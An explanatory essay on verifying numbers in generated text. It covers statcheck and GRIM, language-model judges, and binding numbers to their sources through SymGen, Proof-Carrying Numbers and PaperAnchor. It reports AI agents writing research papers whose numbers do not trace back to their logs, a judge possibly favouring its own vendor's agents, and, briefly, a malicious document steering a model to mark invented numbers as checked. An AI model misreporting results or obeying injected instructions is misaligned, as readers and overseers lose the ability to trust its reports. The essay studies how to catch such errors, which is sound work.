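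Statcheck's developers had also argued that corrections were too rare to matter, because only nine of the 30,717 articles they downloaded contained the words "Huynh-Feldt". Schmidt pointed out that two of the 49 hand-checked articles used this correction. If the true rate were nine in 30,000, the chance of that would be about one in 10,000. The developers' second study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), conceded that corrections were more common than the developers had estimated, but found that corrections didn't explain the high error rates. Of 798 inconsistent results in a selection of articles, 97 (12%) were associated with a correction. For the Greenhouse–Geisser correction, the figure was 66 of 198.

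Statistical corrections hardly change an estimate of how many errors psychology journals contain, but they can account for most of the flags in a paper full of repeated measurements. A rule that works well for a survey of the literature may therefore be unfit for accusing a particular author. The problem is worse because the rule is applied the same way every time, so a flaw in it affects every paper of the same kind.

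### Sensitivity of 100% or 52%

The second study reports that the program has a sensitivity (recall for the verdict "error") of 85.3% to 100%, a specificity (the share of correct results it leaves unflagged) of 96.0% to 100%, and an accuracy (the share of all its verdicts that are right) of 96.2% to 99.9%. Schmidt calculated a sensitivity of 52% from the same data.

The test used 1,120 hand-coded results from 48 articles. The program could read 685 of them, or 61%. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, reprints the counts for these 685. The two precision and recall columns below are calculated from those counts.

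| Definition of an error | One-tailed option | Errors flagged | False alarms | Errors missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the hand coders judged | off | 34 | 26 | 0 | 57% | 100% |
| As the hand coders judged | on | 29 | 19 | 5 | 60% | 85% |
| Stricter | off | 52 | 8 | 0 | 87% | 100% |
| Stricter | on | 47 | 1 | 5 | 98% | 90% |

The stricter definition counts 18 more results as errors: seven printed as "p = .000" and 11 that combine a corrected p-value with uncorrected degrees of freedom. The program flagged all 18, so its precision is 98% if following a common reporting custom counts as an error and 60% if it doesn't.

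Schmidt used the second row and added the 435 results that the program couldn't read. About 5% of the readable results were wrong. If the same is true of the unreadable ones, they contain about 22 more errors, bringing the total missed to 27 and recall to 29/56, or 52%. Assuming an equal error rate is reasonable, since Nuijten and colleagues had found no sign that error rates differed between results in APA format and others, but it may be slightly pessimistic. The hand coders had originally found 49 errors in these articles, 34 of them among the readable results. Unless their coding changed between the two studies, at most 15 errors were in unreadable results, and recall was at least 59%.

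The high accuracy means little. About 95% of the results were correct, so a program that never flagged anything would be about 95% accurate.

The developers' recall figure is the chance that the program flags an error in a result it can read, while Schmidt's is the chance that it flags an error anywhere in the paper. A reader needs to know Schmidt's figure before trusting a paper with no flags.

An error in the published counts also gives a small example of how rules can help. Pleunes recalculated the percentages in the table and found one that didn't fit, because the table listed five false alarms instead of one. Nuijten and colleagues have since corrected it.

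### Results the program can't read

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck IS FLAWED BY DESIGN AND NO VALID SPELL CHECKER*, objects to the extraction step. Böschen, who developed a rival extractor, gave statcheck 187 invented results. It missed those with a semicolon instead of a comma, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, two spaces after a comma, or a measure of effect size before the p-value. The last gap is serious because psychologists have long urged authors to report effect sizes. Statcheck also misread some results as chi-square tests, including strings such as "A(12)=.3, p<.05" and values of R², which measures how well a statistical model fits the data. Because the results were invented, the test can't show how often these errors occur in real papers.

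Böschen's most important point is that statcheck's users can't tell an unread result ("not reached") from one that passed ("consistent"). Nature's *'Spell-Checker for Statistics' Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature* reported on a study that linked the program's use in peer review to fewer errors, but Böschen replies that many results may pass journals' checks because the program doesn't recognize them. Users do get one clue from the output, which includes the share of detected p-values that belonged to a complete APA result.

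The developers had acknowledged from the start that the program depends on format. *Making error detection easier* (2015), a guest post by one of them on Retraction Watch, says that the only essential condition for such a program is a very specific reporting standard. Such a standard is hard to impose on thousands of human authors but easier to impose on a language model, because software can reject a draft until every result is in the required format. The 61% detection rate therefore may not apply to model-written text. The problem with corrected p-values would still apply, unless the format also has a place for ε.

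### Impossible averages

The GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), developed by Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, needs only an average and the number of answers behind it. It applies when every answer is a whole number, as on a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. The answers must then add up to a whole number. If N people answer and the paper gives the mean M to D decimal places, the total must lie in the interval

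[(M − ½ · 10^(−D)) · N, (M + ½ · 10^(−D)) · N),

which includes its lower end but not its upper end. If the interval contains no whole number, the mean is impossible.

Suppose a paper reports a mean of 3.48 from 20 whole-number answers. That mean is impossible, because a total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. With 20 answers, every possible mean is a multiple of 0.05, so only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings can occur. If a misprint replaced the decimals at random, the test would catch it about 80% of the time. The test catches fewer errors as the number of answers grows, and from 100 answers upward almost any mean with two decimals is possible.

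The test also works for percentages. If the summary of run R-118 had said that M2 passed 76.4% of 240 tasks, the number passed would have to lie between 183.24 and 183.48. No whole number lies in that range, so a checker could reject the claim without knowing that the true count was 183.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes how the test goes wrong when its assumptions fail. In a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, a critic applied GRIM-style checks and flagged several means as impossible. The experimenters replied that each score was an average of two or three ratings, which makes more means possible. In the example above, if each of the 20 people had given three ratings, there would be 60 answers, and a total of 209 would give a mean of 3.483, which rounds to the supposedly impossible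 3.48.

### Using a model to read and a rule to judge

Pleunes tried to solve the extraction problem with a language model and left the arithmetic to code. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read each article in 500-word segments and listed the type of test, the degrees of freedom, the test statistic and the p-value. It also recorded whether the test was one-tailed and, where the article gave it, the value of ε. A Python program then recomputed the p-value.

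Pleunes tested this on 40 of the articles from the validity study, for which the hand-coded file listed 869 results. The script found 805 of them, or 92.6%. Of the 64 it missed, 51 shouldn't have been in the file, mostly because the article gave no p-value. Excluding those 51, the script found 98.4%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the original program's 61%, because Pleunes left out eight articles with results in tables that were missing from the web versions. But even if the script had found nothing in those eight, it would have read 805 of the 1,120 results, compared with 685 for the original.

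By the hand coders' definition, the script correctly flagged 53 errors, missed one and raised 11 false alarms, a precision of 83%. Seven of the false alarms were results printed as "p = .000". In three others the model misread the sign before the p-value, for example reading "<" as ">", and in one it mistook a one-tailed test for a two-tailed one. The model's output varied between passes, so the rule was repeatable but did not always receive the same list of claims. Pleunes therefore needed several passes and kept the most frequent answer. Three passes cost about two cents per article.

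The same approach failed with GRIM. Pleunes had the larger GPT-4o look for averages of whole-number answers in another 40 articles, and the script flagged 117 averages as impossible. Only 20 of these were among the 61 that Brown and Heathers had marked in their own copies. Brown acknowledged that those notes are incomplete, so a few of the other 97 flags may be right. But 13 of those 97 came from articles with nothing the test could apply to.

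The difference comes from where the information is. An APA result puts all its numbers side by side, while a GRIM check may need an average from a table, a sample size from two pages earlier, and a description of the questionnaire from somewhere else. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. Structured data would remove much of the difficulty anyway, because a record can explicitly include the number of tasks (240) and how each is scored (pass or fail), though the checker would still have to find the right record.

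### Writing a rule

Most of the errors in these studies came from assumptions built into the rules, and few came from the arithmetic. Units are one source of error. For example, the record stores R-118's score as a fraction, but the summary gives it as a percentage. Commas can also be ambiguous, since the comma separates two degrees of freedom in "F(1,234)" but marks the thousands in "t(1,234)". Böschen found that statcheck doesn't read the second form.

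Pleunes's script missed its one error because Python turned a printed "4.00" into a number with a single decimal, which made the allowed range too wide. A checker should therefore count the decimals in the original text before converting it to a number. Sometimes, though, the author has already dropped a trailing zero. For example, the mean of 16 whole-number answers can round to 3.4 but not to 3.40, so a printed "3.4" is impossible only if the author shortened it from 3.40.

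Rounding conventions affect the GRIM test too. For "76.2% of 240 tasks", the interval of possible counts runs from 182.76 up to but not including 183, so the test rejects the percentage even though Python's rounding would produce it from the correct count of 183. Accepting both ends of the interval, as Klymenko's tolerance does, avoids the problem.

The tolerance should depend on how the inputs were rounded. If the checker computes M2's rise from the stored scores, it only has to allow for the rounding of the number in the text. If it has to use two percentages from the text, each rounded to one decimal, their difference can be off by up to another 0.1 points. A single tolerance for all claims would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

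Finally, whoever writes a rule has to decide what happens when a claim breaks it. If M2 supposedly passed more tasks than it attempted, something must be wrong, so the rule can safely block the text. Other violations are errors only if some assumption holds. By default, statcheck's web version assumes that every test is two-tailed. An option makes it search the whole paper for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", and if it finds one of these words, it accepts any result that would be correct as a one-tailed test. In the validity study, this option removed seven false alarms but hid five real errors. A rule can also give a warning instead of accepting or rejecting a result. The R package prints a message when some of the mismatches might be one-tailed tests and advises the user to check the paper. The 2026 commentary on GRIM similarly recommends stating the condition with the result,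 for example that a mean is inconsistent "if the variable was integer-scored and N is correct".

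## The case for a language model as judge

Much of what a summary asserts is expressed in words rather than numbers. Suppose M2 had passed 95 tasks in its first run and the summary of run R-118 said that it had "nearly doubled" that result. This is fair, since 183/95 is 1.93. But a program can confirm it only if it has rules for treating "doubled" as a ratio, choosing which two counts to divide, and deciding how far below 2 "nearly" can reach. "M2 failed fewer than one task in four" is also true (57 of 240 is 23.75%), although neither number in it occurs in the record. "M2 was the only other model to pass more than 180 tasks" is even harder to check, because it implies that M2 passed more than 180, that a model mentioned earlier did too, and that no third model did. A checker needs the preceding sentences and every model's results.

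A programmer could write a rule for each of these phrases, but not for every phrase a writer might choose. Even Scrutinizer left "scarcely grows" to an expert. Supporters of model judges argue that only a reader can tell what a sentence means, and that language models now read well enough to do so. A judge could also catch a false sentence that has the right numbers, such as "M2 failed 183 of 240 tasks". A team only has to edit the judge's instructions to make it check for something new.

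### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest design, the judge receives a record, a text and instructions, and returns a score for the whole text. A score doesn't tell anyone what to fix, so other judges also mark the words that are wrong. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, write this as

A = LLM(prompt(Y, C, G, X)),

where Y is the text, C a list of error categories, G the guidelines for applying them and X the source data. The output A is a list of annotations. Each gives the start and end of a span (a passage in the text), a category and a reason. The model writes the reason first, so it has to explain the problem before it picks a category. For R-118's summary, a good judge would mark "because it planned better" as "not checkable" and give as its reason that no field describes planning.

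Some judges answer narrower questions. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, ask the judge three questions about each text: whether the record supports every fact, whether all names and values are correct, and whether the text reverses or contradicts any relation. The judge answers each with true or false and a short explanation. To find omissions, they check whether the text describes each fact in the record.

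A judge can also take one claim at a time. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studies research papers written by AI agents. Its verifier receives a number with the text around it, the three entries in the agent's result files that match it best, and the guide that human annotators used. It returns one of four labels: traceable, wrong source, not found, or not a claim. Unlike a judge that reads the whole text, this design requires extracting the claims first.

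### Agreement with human raters

In *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) compared 29 methods of assessing whether a text matches its structured source. The records consist of triples, such as (Austria, language, Austrian German). The first of two datasets has 100 records and texts from WebNLG 2017, a public benchmark. For the second, five systems wrote new texts from facts about 100 people and cities in the public database DBpedia. None of the methods could have been trained on these new texts, though the language models may well have known the facts. Three people rated each text on a three-point scale for whether it correctly represented its record.

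The table gives the best correlation with the average human rating for each class of method (Pearson's r, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). It omits the minus sign for distance measures. Huidrom and colleagues ran every method twice, once on the triples in their original notation and once after replacing vertical bars, underscores and line-break codes with spaces.

| Class of method (number tested) | WebNLG 2017, original | WebNLG 2017, cleaned | New data, original | New data, cleaned |
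|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance and sets of shared words (4) | 0.290 | 0.321 | 0.384 | 0.400 |
| Overlap of words and phrases (11) | 0.329 | 0.379 | 0.400 | 0.387 |
| Similarity of embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers (7) | 0.518 | 0.582 | 0.662 | 0.670 |
| Models trained to score or compare sentences (3) | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| Language models as judges (4) | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.727 | 0.729 |

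Methods that count shared words do badly, as expected, because a faithful text can reword the record and a false one can reuse its words. The language models score highest in both columns that use the original notation. In the last column, BLEURT, a smaller model trained on human ratings, is ahead by 0.004. That difference is not meaningful with only 100 texts, because the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.62 to 0.81.

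Huidrom and colleagues point out that correlations above 0.8 are common when the source is a text, so checking prose against data seems to be harder for these methods. A correlation of 0.73 means that a judge's scores account for about half of the variation in the human ratings. Some of the rest may be noise, since each human rating averages only three votes on a three-point scale. The judges were also weak by current standards. Command R+, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, used separately and in combination, are all more than two years old.

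### What newer judges find and miss

Priyanka and colleagues used two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with reasoning switched off. To validate them, one author labelled 220 texts that two systems had written from WebNLG records, and another reviewed the disputed verdicts.

| Problem in the text | Cases | Found by DeepSeek | Found by GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, or wrong name or value | 10 | 10 | 8 |
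| Omitted fact | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The judges were much worse at catching a third kind of problem, plausible additions that the record doesn't support. They flagged only one of the 12, even though they were explicitly asked whether the record supported every fact. They also raised false alarms. DeepSeek was right about 12 of the 27 texts it flagged for a false or unsupported statement, and GLM was right about 11 of 16.

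The missed additions weaken the argument for judges where it should be strongest. A fixed rule can't assess an addition like "because it planned better", but a careful checker at least reports it as "not reached", whereas a judge that misses it marks it as supported by the record. However, twelve cases is a small sample, and larger models that reason before answering may do better.

People also find it hard to agree on which statements are unsupported. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark errors in texts about weather, ice hockey, phones and other subjects, written from JSON, CSV and Markdown records. Three people checked 240 of the texts. Their agreement was high on incorrect facts (0.81, where 1 is perfect) but much lower on what was "not checkable" or "misleading".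 GPT-5.1 ranked the text-writing systems much as the people did, with a correlation above 0.90. That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a ranking averages over many texts and individual mistakes can cancel out.

Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder than noticing that something is wrong. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported passages. On texts written from structured data, the judge reached an F1 of 92% for deciding whether a text contained any error, but 66% for marking the right characters. GPT-5, which had no such training, scored 46% for marking characters. It found 74% of the characters that people had marked, but people had marked only 33% of the characters it flagged.

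Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms may be errors that the annotators missed. Kasner and colleagues reviewed a sample of annotations by hand and judged about half of the models' correct, compared with 45% of those by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. The comparison is loose because half of the models' sample came from a different task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. Even the models' correct annotations overlapped little with the crowdworkers'. The models' mistakes included flagging rounded values as errors and reporting wind-speed data as missing when it was there. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini, so a model can check every text when a company could afford to have people check only a few.

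### Errors shared with the writer

If the writer and the judge are the same model, or two models with similar training, the judge may accept the writer's mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the questions had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

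The usual reply is to use a different model as judge. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. The experiment also can't show how often a model overlooks its own mistakes, because the errors were planted.

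A judge with access to the record also has an advantage over a model answering quiz questions from memory. Even if the judge and the model that wrote the text would both give 188 from memory as the number of tasks M2 passed, the judge can read the correct number, 183, in the record. But the record doesn't prevent an error if both models count tasks that M2 passed only on a second attempt as "passed".

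### The same data in another format

In Huidrom and colleagues' test, replacing a few symbols with spaces cut the combined judges' correlation on WebNLG 2017 from 0.635 to 0.367, even though the facts stayed the same. They think the models had almost certainly trained on this dataset, and that the original notation helped the models recognize which text belonged to which record. On their new dataset, the same change had almost no effect (0.716 and 0.720), which fits this explanation, but they didn't test the explanation directly.

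The judge's performance also depends on its instructions. When Kasner and colleagues left out the detailed guidelines, Llama 3.3's F1 against their own annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.11, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Adding five worked examples to the original prompt raised Llama's F1 from 0.20 to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.21, so a prompt change that helps one model can hurt another.

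Kasner and colleagues recommend writing detailed guidelines and comparing the judge's annotations with an expert-labelled sample. This answers the objection as long as the setup stays the same. A team that switches to a new model or renames its fields would have to repeat the comparison, because a judge that has become less accurate still returns well-formed verdicts.

### Two judges, thirty papers

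The choice of judge can decide whether a text passes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which each of nine AI agents tried to write 15 research papers, one for each of 15 open problems. The official judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, read each paper and the agent's code, logs and results, and checked them against a list of yes/no criteria. Some criteria concern integrity, such as whether the reported numbers trace back to recorded outputs. One paper, for example, reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. A paper had to meet every integrity criterion to pass, and 21 of the 135 did.

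Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same prompt, criteria and grading code.

| | Second judge passed | Second judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Official judge passed** | 5 | 1 |
| **Official judge failed** | 7 | 17 |

Of the 30 papers, the second judge passed 12 and the official judge passed 6. They agreed on 22, but two judges handing out 12 and 6 passes at random would agree on about 17. On individual integrity criteria, they agreed 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38.

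Random variation doesn't explain the gap. When regrading the same papers, the second judge gave the same answer on 98% to 100% of criteria and the official judge on 93% to 99%, although the second judge regraded only four papers. This consistency doesn't show that either judge is accurate, because a checker can apply the same wrong standard every time, as Statcheck did when it flagged correctly reported p-values.

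The second judge was only slightly less strict, marking an average of 5.4 percentage points fewer of a paper's integrity criteria as failed, or about one criterion per paper. Because a paper fails if it misses a single criterion, this small difference doubled the number of passes. A benchmark's results would depend less on the judge if it reported the share of criteria met.

The second judge was most lenient towards agents built on Anthropic's own models. For these agents, the share of criteria it marked as failed was 8.6 points lower than the official judge's, compared with 3.8 points lower for open-weight models and 2.2 for OpenAI's. This could be favouritism, but differences this large between the groups could easily arise by chance (p = 0.26). The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not be the only cause of their disagreement.

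Supporters of judges can reply that the two judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order. Priyanka and colleagues' judges also ranked the systems similarly, although GLM was more lenient about facts. A judge may therefore be good enough to choose between two writing models even if its pass rate means little by itself. Fixed rules also depend on someone's choice of standard, as with statcheck and corrected p-values, but anyone can read the rule and see which standard it applies. A judge gives reasons, but Kasner and colleagues found only about half of them correct, and sometimes a model marked a passage as an error but wrote in its explanation that the passage agreed with the data.

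## The case for binding numbers to their source while writing

When a language model writes that M2 passed 183 of 240 tasks, it takes the 183 from one field of run R-118's record. The finished sentence keeps the number but not the name of the field, so any later check, whether by fixed rules or a model judge, has to infer where the number came from. That is easy in a record with seven fields but much harder in a research project's files, which can hold hundreds of thousands of values. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) altered every decimal number in papers based on such files and found that most of the altered numbers still had a plausible match somewhere in the data.

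Supporters of binding want the model to name the source of each number as it writes. A program can then look up that one value instead of searching the data for a match.

### Templates and symbolic references

The oldest way to bind numbers to their source is a template. A programmer writes "On [date], [model] passed [passed] of [tasks] tasks", and software fills in the blanks for every run. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) traces such systems back to 1983. A well-built template can't misquote a field, and template software scored 99% in Wiseman and colleagues' basketball test. But someone has to write a template for each kind of text, and the results can sound robotic.

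SymGen, a method by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, has a language model write a new template for each text, with references such as `{{ passed }}` in place of the values. A reference can include arithmetic, so M2's rise of 5.25 points could be written as `{{ 100 * (score - previous_score) }}`. In one basketball summary, GPT-4 calculated the half-time points with a reference that added two quarter scores.

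Three of the SymGen researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 RotoWire games. GPT-4's references pointed to the right field 99.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5's did 99.8% of the time. A program that searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked every occurrence to that field was right 46% and 35% of the time, respectively. This supports the case for declaring the source while writing, but the comparison favors SymGen because the search ignored context. In 2017, Wiseman and colleagues' classifier, which used the sentence around each number, was right over 90% of the time.

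Writing with references made some texts worse. In up to 4% of the biographies and game summaries, software couldn't resolve a reference and replaced it with "undefined". On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers fell from 94% to 66%. GPT-4's share fell by only six points, so newer models may show no drop.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether the references help readers. Sixty people each checked four game summaries against the statistics. In two of the summaries, hovering over a number showed which field it came from. To create errors, the researchers replaced one reference with another whose value differed by at most two, so the hover text would show, for example, that a player's "rebounds" were really assists. With the references, readers took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no better at finding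 the errors. The researchers say the lack of improvement in accuracy makes sense because references don't change whether a text is correct. This explanation is weak, since the readers' task was to find errors and the references exposed them.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A model using SymGen can still type a wrong number as ordinary text. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a protocol that shows readers which numbers a program has checked. The World Bank, where Solatorio works, publishes development statistics that people increasingly read through chatbots. Solatorio's blog post for the Bank, *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, argues that a chatbot's average accuracy is little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular number is right. It adds that a citation doesn't settle this either, because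 a model can cite the correct dataset and still misquote it.

When a user asks a question, the software first retrieves the relevant data. Solatorio calls each retrieved value a "claim", although it is an entry in the source and not a statement in the text. An entry has seven parts:

c = ⟨id, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩.

For economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, the indicator is GDP growth, the entity is PHL, the time is 2024, and the unit u is percent. The metadata m can include the dataset version. The paper's worked example gives the value v\* as 5.7, but its demonstration retrieves the unrounded 5.69201612823412.

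The model still types the number, but it has to put it inside a tag with the entry's identifier, such as `<claim id="0328">5.69</claim>`. A program then compares the tagged number with the entry. How closely they have to match depends on a policy, which the data's publisher or the application's developer sets. If v̂ is the number in the text, converted to the entry's unit, a policy can allow any of four kinds of match:

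- *Exact:* v̂ = v\*.
- *Rounded* to d decimals: round_d(v̂) = round_d(v\*).
- *Alias:* v̂ · s = v\* for some permitted factor s, such as 1,000 for "K" or "thousand".
- *Tolerance with a qualifier:* |v̂ − v\*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v\*|), and the tagged text includes a word such as "about". Here δ is an absolute margin and ρ a relative one.

A tagged number passes if it meets at least one condition the policy allows. It is then *Verified*, and the reader sees a badge. A tagged number that fails is *Flagged* and gets a warning. A number without a tag is *Bare* and gets no mark, even if it is correct.

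The program that displays the text adds the badge. If the model added it, the model could put a tick beside an invented number by mistake or by following instructions in a malicious document. Under the protocol, a tick typed by the model does not change the number's status, though a reader could still mistake it for the badge unless the two look different.

### When 6 counts as 5.7

The table shows how three policies would treat different figures for Philippine growth, with 5.692… as the stored value.

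| Tagged number | Exact | Rounded to one decimal | Rounded to a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 | Flagged | Verified | Verified |
| 5.7 | Flagged | Verified | Verified |
| 6 | Flagged | Flagged | Verified |
| 6.4 | Flagged | Flagged | Verified |
| 5.4 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

The exact policy accepts only the full value with its 14 decimals. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote 5.69%, which economists would accept, but the reader saw a warning.

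Under the whole-number policy, 6 passes because 5.692 also rounds to 6. Solatorio presents this as a valid match, but uses 6% in the same paper's introduction as the example of a false figure for Philippine growth. Both can be reasonable, since "growth of 6%" is fine in a headline but too imprecise in a table of forecasts. A reader therefore learns little from "Verified" without also knowing the policy.

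Accepting 6.4 is harder to defend. It passes because the formula rounds both it and the stored value to 6, while 5.4 fails even though it is much closer to the stored value. Rounding only the stored value would fix this, because 6 would still match and 6.4 wouldn't. Klymenko's rule for sensor readings also avoids the problem by taking the precision from the number as printed.

The tolerance policy depends on its two margins. If δ is 0.1 and ρ is 5%, the allowed distance is the larger of 0.1 and 0.285. "About 5.5%" then passes, "about 6%" narrowly fails, and "5.5%" without the qualifier fails.

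The alias rule requires the numbers to be exactly equal after scaling. Solatorio's sample prompt gives the Philippines' GDP in 2020 as 361,751,145,451.597 dollars. Most people would write "$362 billion", which doesn't equal the stored value, and rounding to decimal places doesn't help. A policy could accept it only through the tolerance rule, and the model would have to add "about".

### What the proofs promise

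Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. *Soundness* means that every Verified number matches some entry in the retrieved data under the policy. *Fail-closed* behaviour means that a number stays unverified if its tag is missing, names an entry that doesn't exist, or fails the comparison. The proofs are short because these two properties restate what the program does, but they let a developer replace the language model without proving the properties again.

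*Monotonicity* means that a stricter policy never verifies a number that a looser one would reject. This holds if the looser policy keeps all of the stricter policy's conditions for accepting a number and adds alternatives. It may not hold if a policy only sounds looser. For example, if the stored value is 5.49 and the text says 5.5, the number passes when both are rounded to one decimal, but fails when they are rounded to whole numbers, because they become 5 and 6. A developer who switches from one decimal to whole numbers, expecting only to gain badges, could therefore lose some.

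These properties don't cover the words around the number. If the model writes "Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7%" and tags the number with the Philippine entry, the number is Verified under the one-decimal policy and all the theorems hold. The same is true of "the Philippine economy shrank by 5.7%". A reader who opens the badge's details could notice the wrong country, but SymGen's user study gives little reason to rely on that. Putting a real number in the wrong place is common enough that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker specifically for that error.

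In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated text gets the direction of an effect wrong. They had models summarize the results of 30 clinical trials, each of which had found a significant increase or decrease. In one method, the model chose values for the slots of a fixed template and software produced the text. Of the 119 summaries from this method that stated a clear direction, 17 (14.3%) had it backwards. When the models wrote freely, 14 of 117 (12.0%) did. The difference is too small to show that using slots increased these errors, but it clearly didn't eliminate them.

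Fan and colleagues' remedy is to bind whole statements to the source. A program first fixes the numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the text may express it, and the model writes only the sentences in between. None of the 116 summaries with a clear direction got it backwards, which was nearly guaranteed because the program copied the direction from the benchmark's labels. Binding whole statements can also prevent a subtler error. In one study of obesity, 10,041 brain connections differed significantly between obese people and people of normal weight, but only 8 did after the analysis adjusted for body mass index. A report that gives only the first number is accurate but misleading. Fan and colleagues' program put both numbers into one statement. The drawback is that someone has to define in advance what a report may state, as with the old templates.

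### Missing tags and misplaced trust

Solatorio acknowledges that a model may leave numbers untagged, that a badly chosen policy can reject good numbers or pass poor ones, and that readers may take a badge as a guarantee of the whole answer. The protocol also doesn't verify the dataset itself.

The World Bank has since made the protocol an option in Data360 Chat, a chatbot for development statistics, and the World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* code repository has packages for TypeScript and Python. The chatbot's documentation, *Data AI Chatbot*, promises that users can "See which numbers you can trust" and describes an unverified number as one the model gave without support from the data. Both descriptions are too strong, because a badge shows only that a number matches the entry in its tag, and a number without a badge may be a correct copy that the model did not tag.

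The World Bank blog post says that the system "never depends on the model behaving correctly". This is true in that a missing tag can't produce a false badge. But if the model tags only half of its numbers, the other half look like guesses, and readers may learn to ignore the difference. Solatorio's paper concedes that the protocol's usefulness depends on the model's cooperation.

It is therefore important to know how often models leave out tags, but there is little evidence. Solatorio reports "reasonable recall" in early experiments but gives no figure. The closest measurement for a similar system is in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The writing model links sentences that contain numbers to lines in the experiment log. A program compared 639 numbers with their log lines, and 627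 (98.1%) matched. Most of the 12 mismatches were mistakes by the program, such as treating the memory size of a graphics card as a result. This percentage measures whether the links led to the right numbers, not how many numbers had no link. The test also accepted differences of up to 5%, so "M2 passed 190 tasks" would pass when the logged number is 183.

### Making the tag compulsory

Nguyen and Bagci's system, PaperAnchor, requires an AI agent writing a research paper to tag each number with the name of a "recipe", a few lines of Python that compute the unrounded value from the raw data. It treats an untagged number as an error. Software reruns the recipe and accepts the number if it matches the result to the printed precision, using the same tolerance as Klymenko's rule. The recipe can't contain the printed number or read it from the agent's own notes. For R-118, a recipe could count the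 passed tasks, divide by 240 and return the percentage, 76.25. Recipes can therefore cover percentages, averages and differences, which Solatorio's protocol leaves for future work.

Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 drafts and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise them in response to a review. Without any check, it corrected 61. When it was given an explanation of the recipes and the check as an optional tool, it corrected 67. When the check ran automatically after every edit and reported the right values, it corrected 137 and deleted the other number. Every planted error was in a number that already had a working recipe, so the check was certain to detect it. The agent never changed a recipe to fit a wrong number, even when it was instructed not to weaken the paper's main results.

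The automatic check also solved the tagging problem. With this check, or a version that blocked faulty edits, the agent added roughly 620 new numbers, and all but one passed, which required a tag. When the rules were only in the instructions, some new numbers stayed untagged, though Nguyen and Bagci don't say how many. But the extra work made the agent write less, adding 10 to 13 numbers per paper under the tagging rules compared with about 31 without them.

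In another test, Nguyen and Bagci compared recipes with checks that had no recipes, using 300 numbers that agents had added to papers on their own. Two people recomputed 122 of the numbers, including those that looked doubtful, and found 16 errors.

| Check | Errors found (of 16) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a matching stored value | 3 | 8 |
| Rerun the writer's recipe | 14 | 27 |
| Audit of the finished paper by Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 10 |
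| Recipe or audit | 16 | 31 |

The search did badly because most of the new numbers were calculated and appeared in no file. Recipes found far more errors, but about two-thirds of their flags were false alarms. The audit weakens the argument that a checker without the writer's help can only guess. In it, Opus read the data, worked out what each number should be, and found almost as many errors as the recipes with far fewer false alarms, though Nguyen and Bagci chose its threshold after seeing the results. The audit takes more computation because a large model has to read every finished draft, while rerunning the recipes usually takes less than a second.

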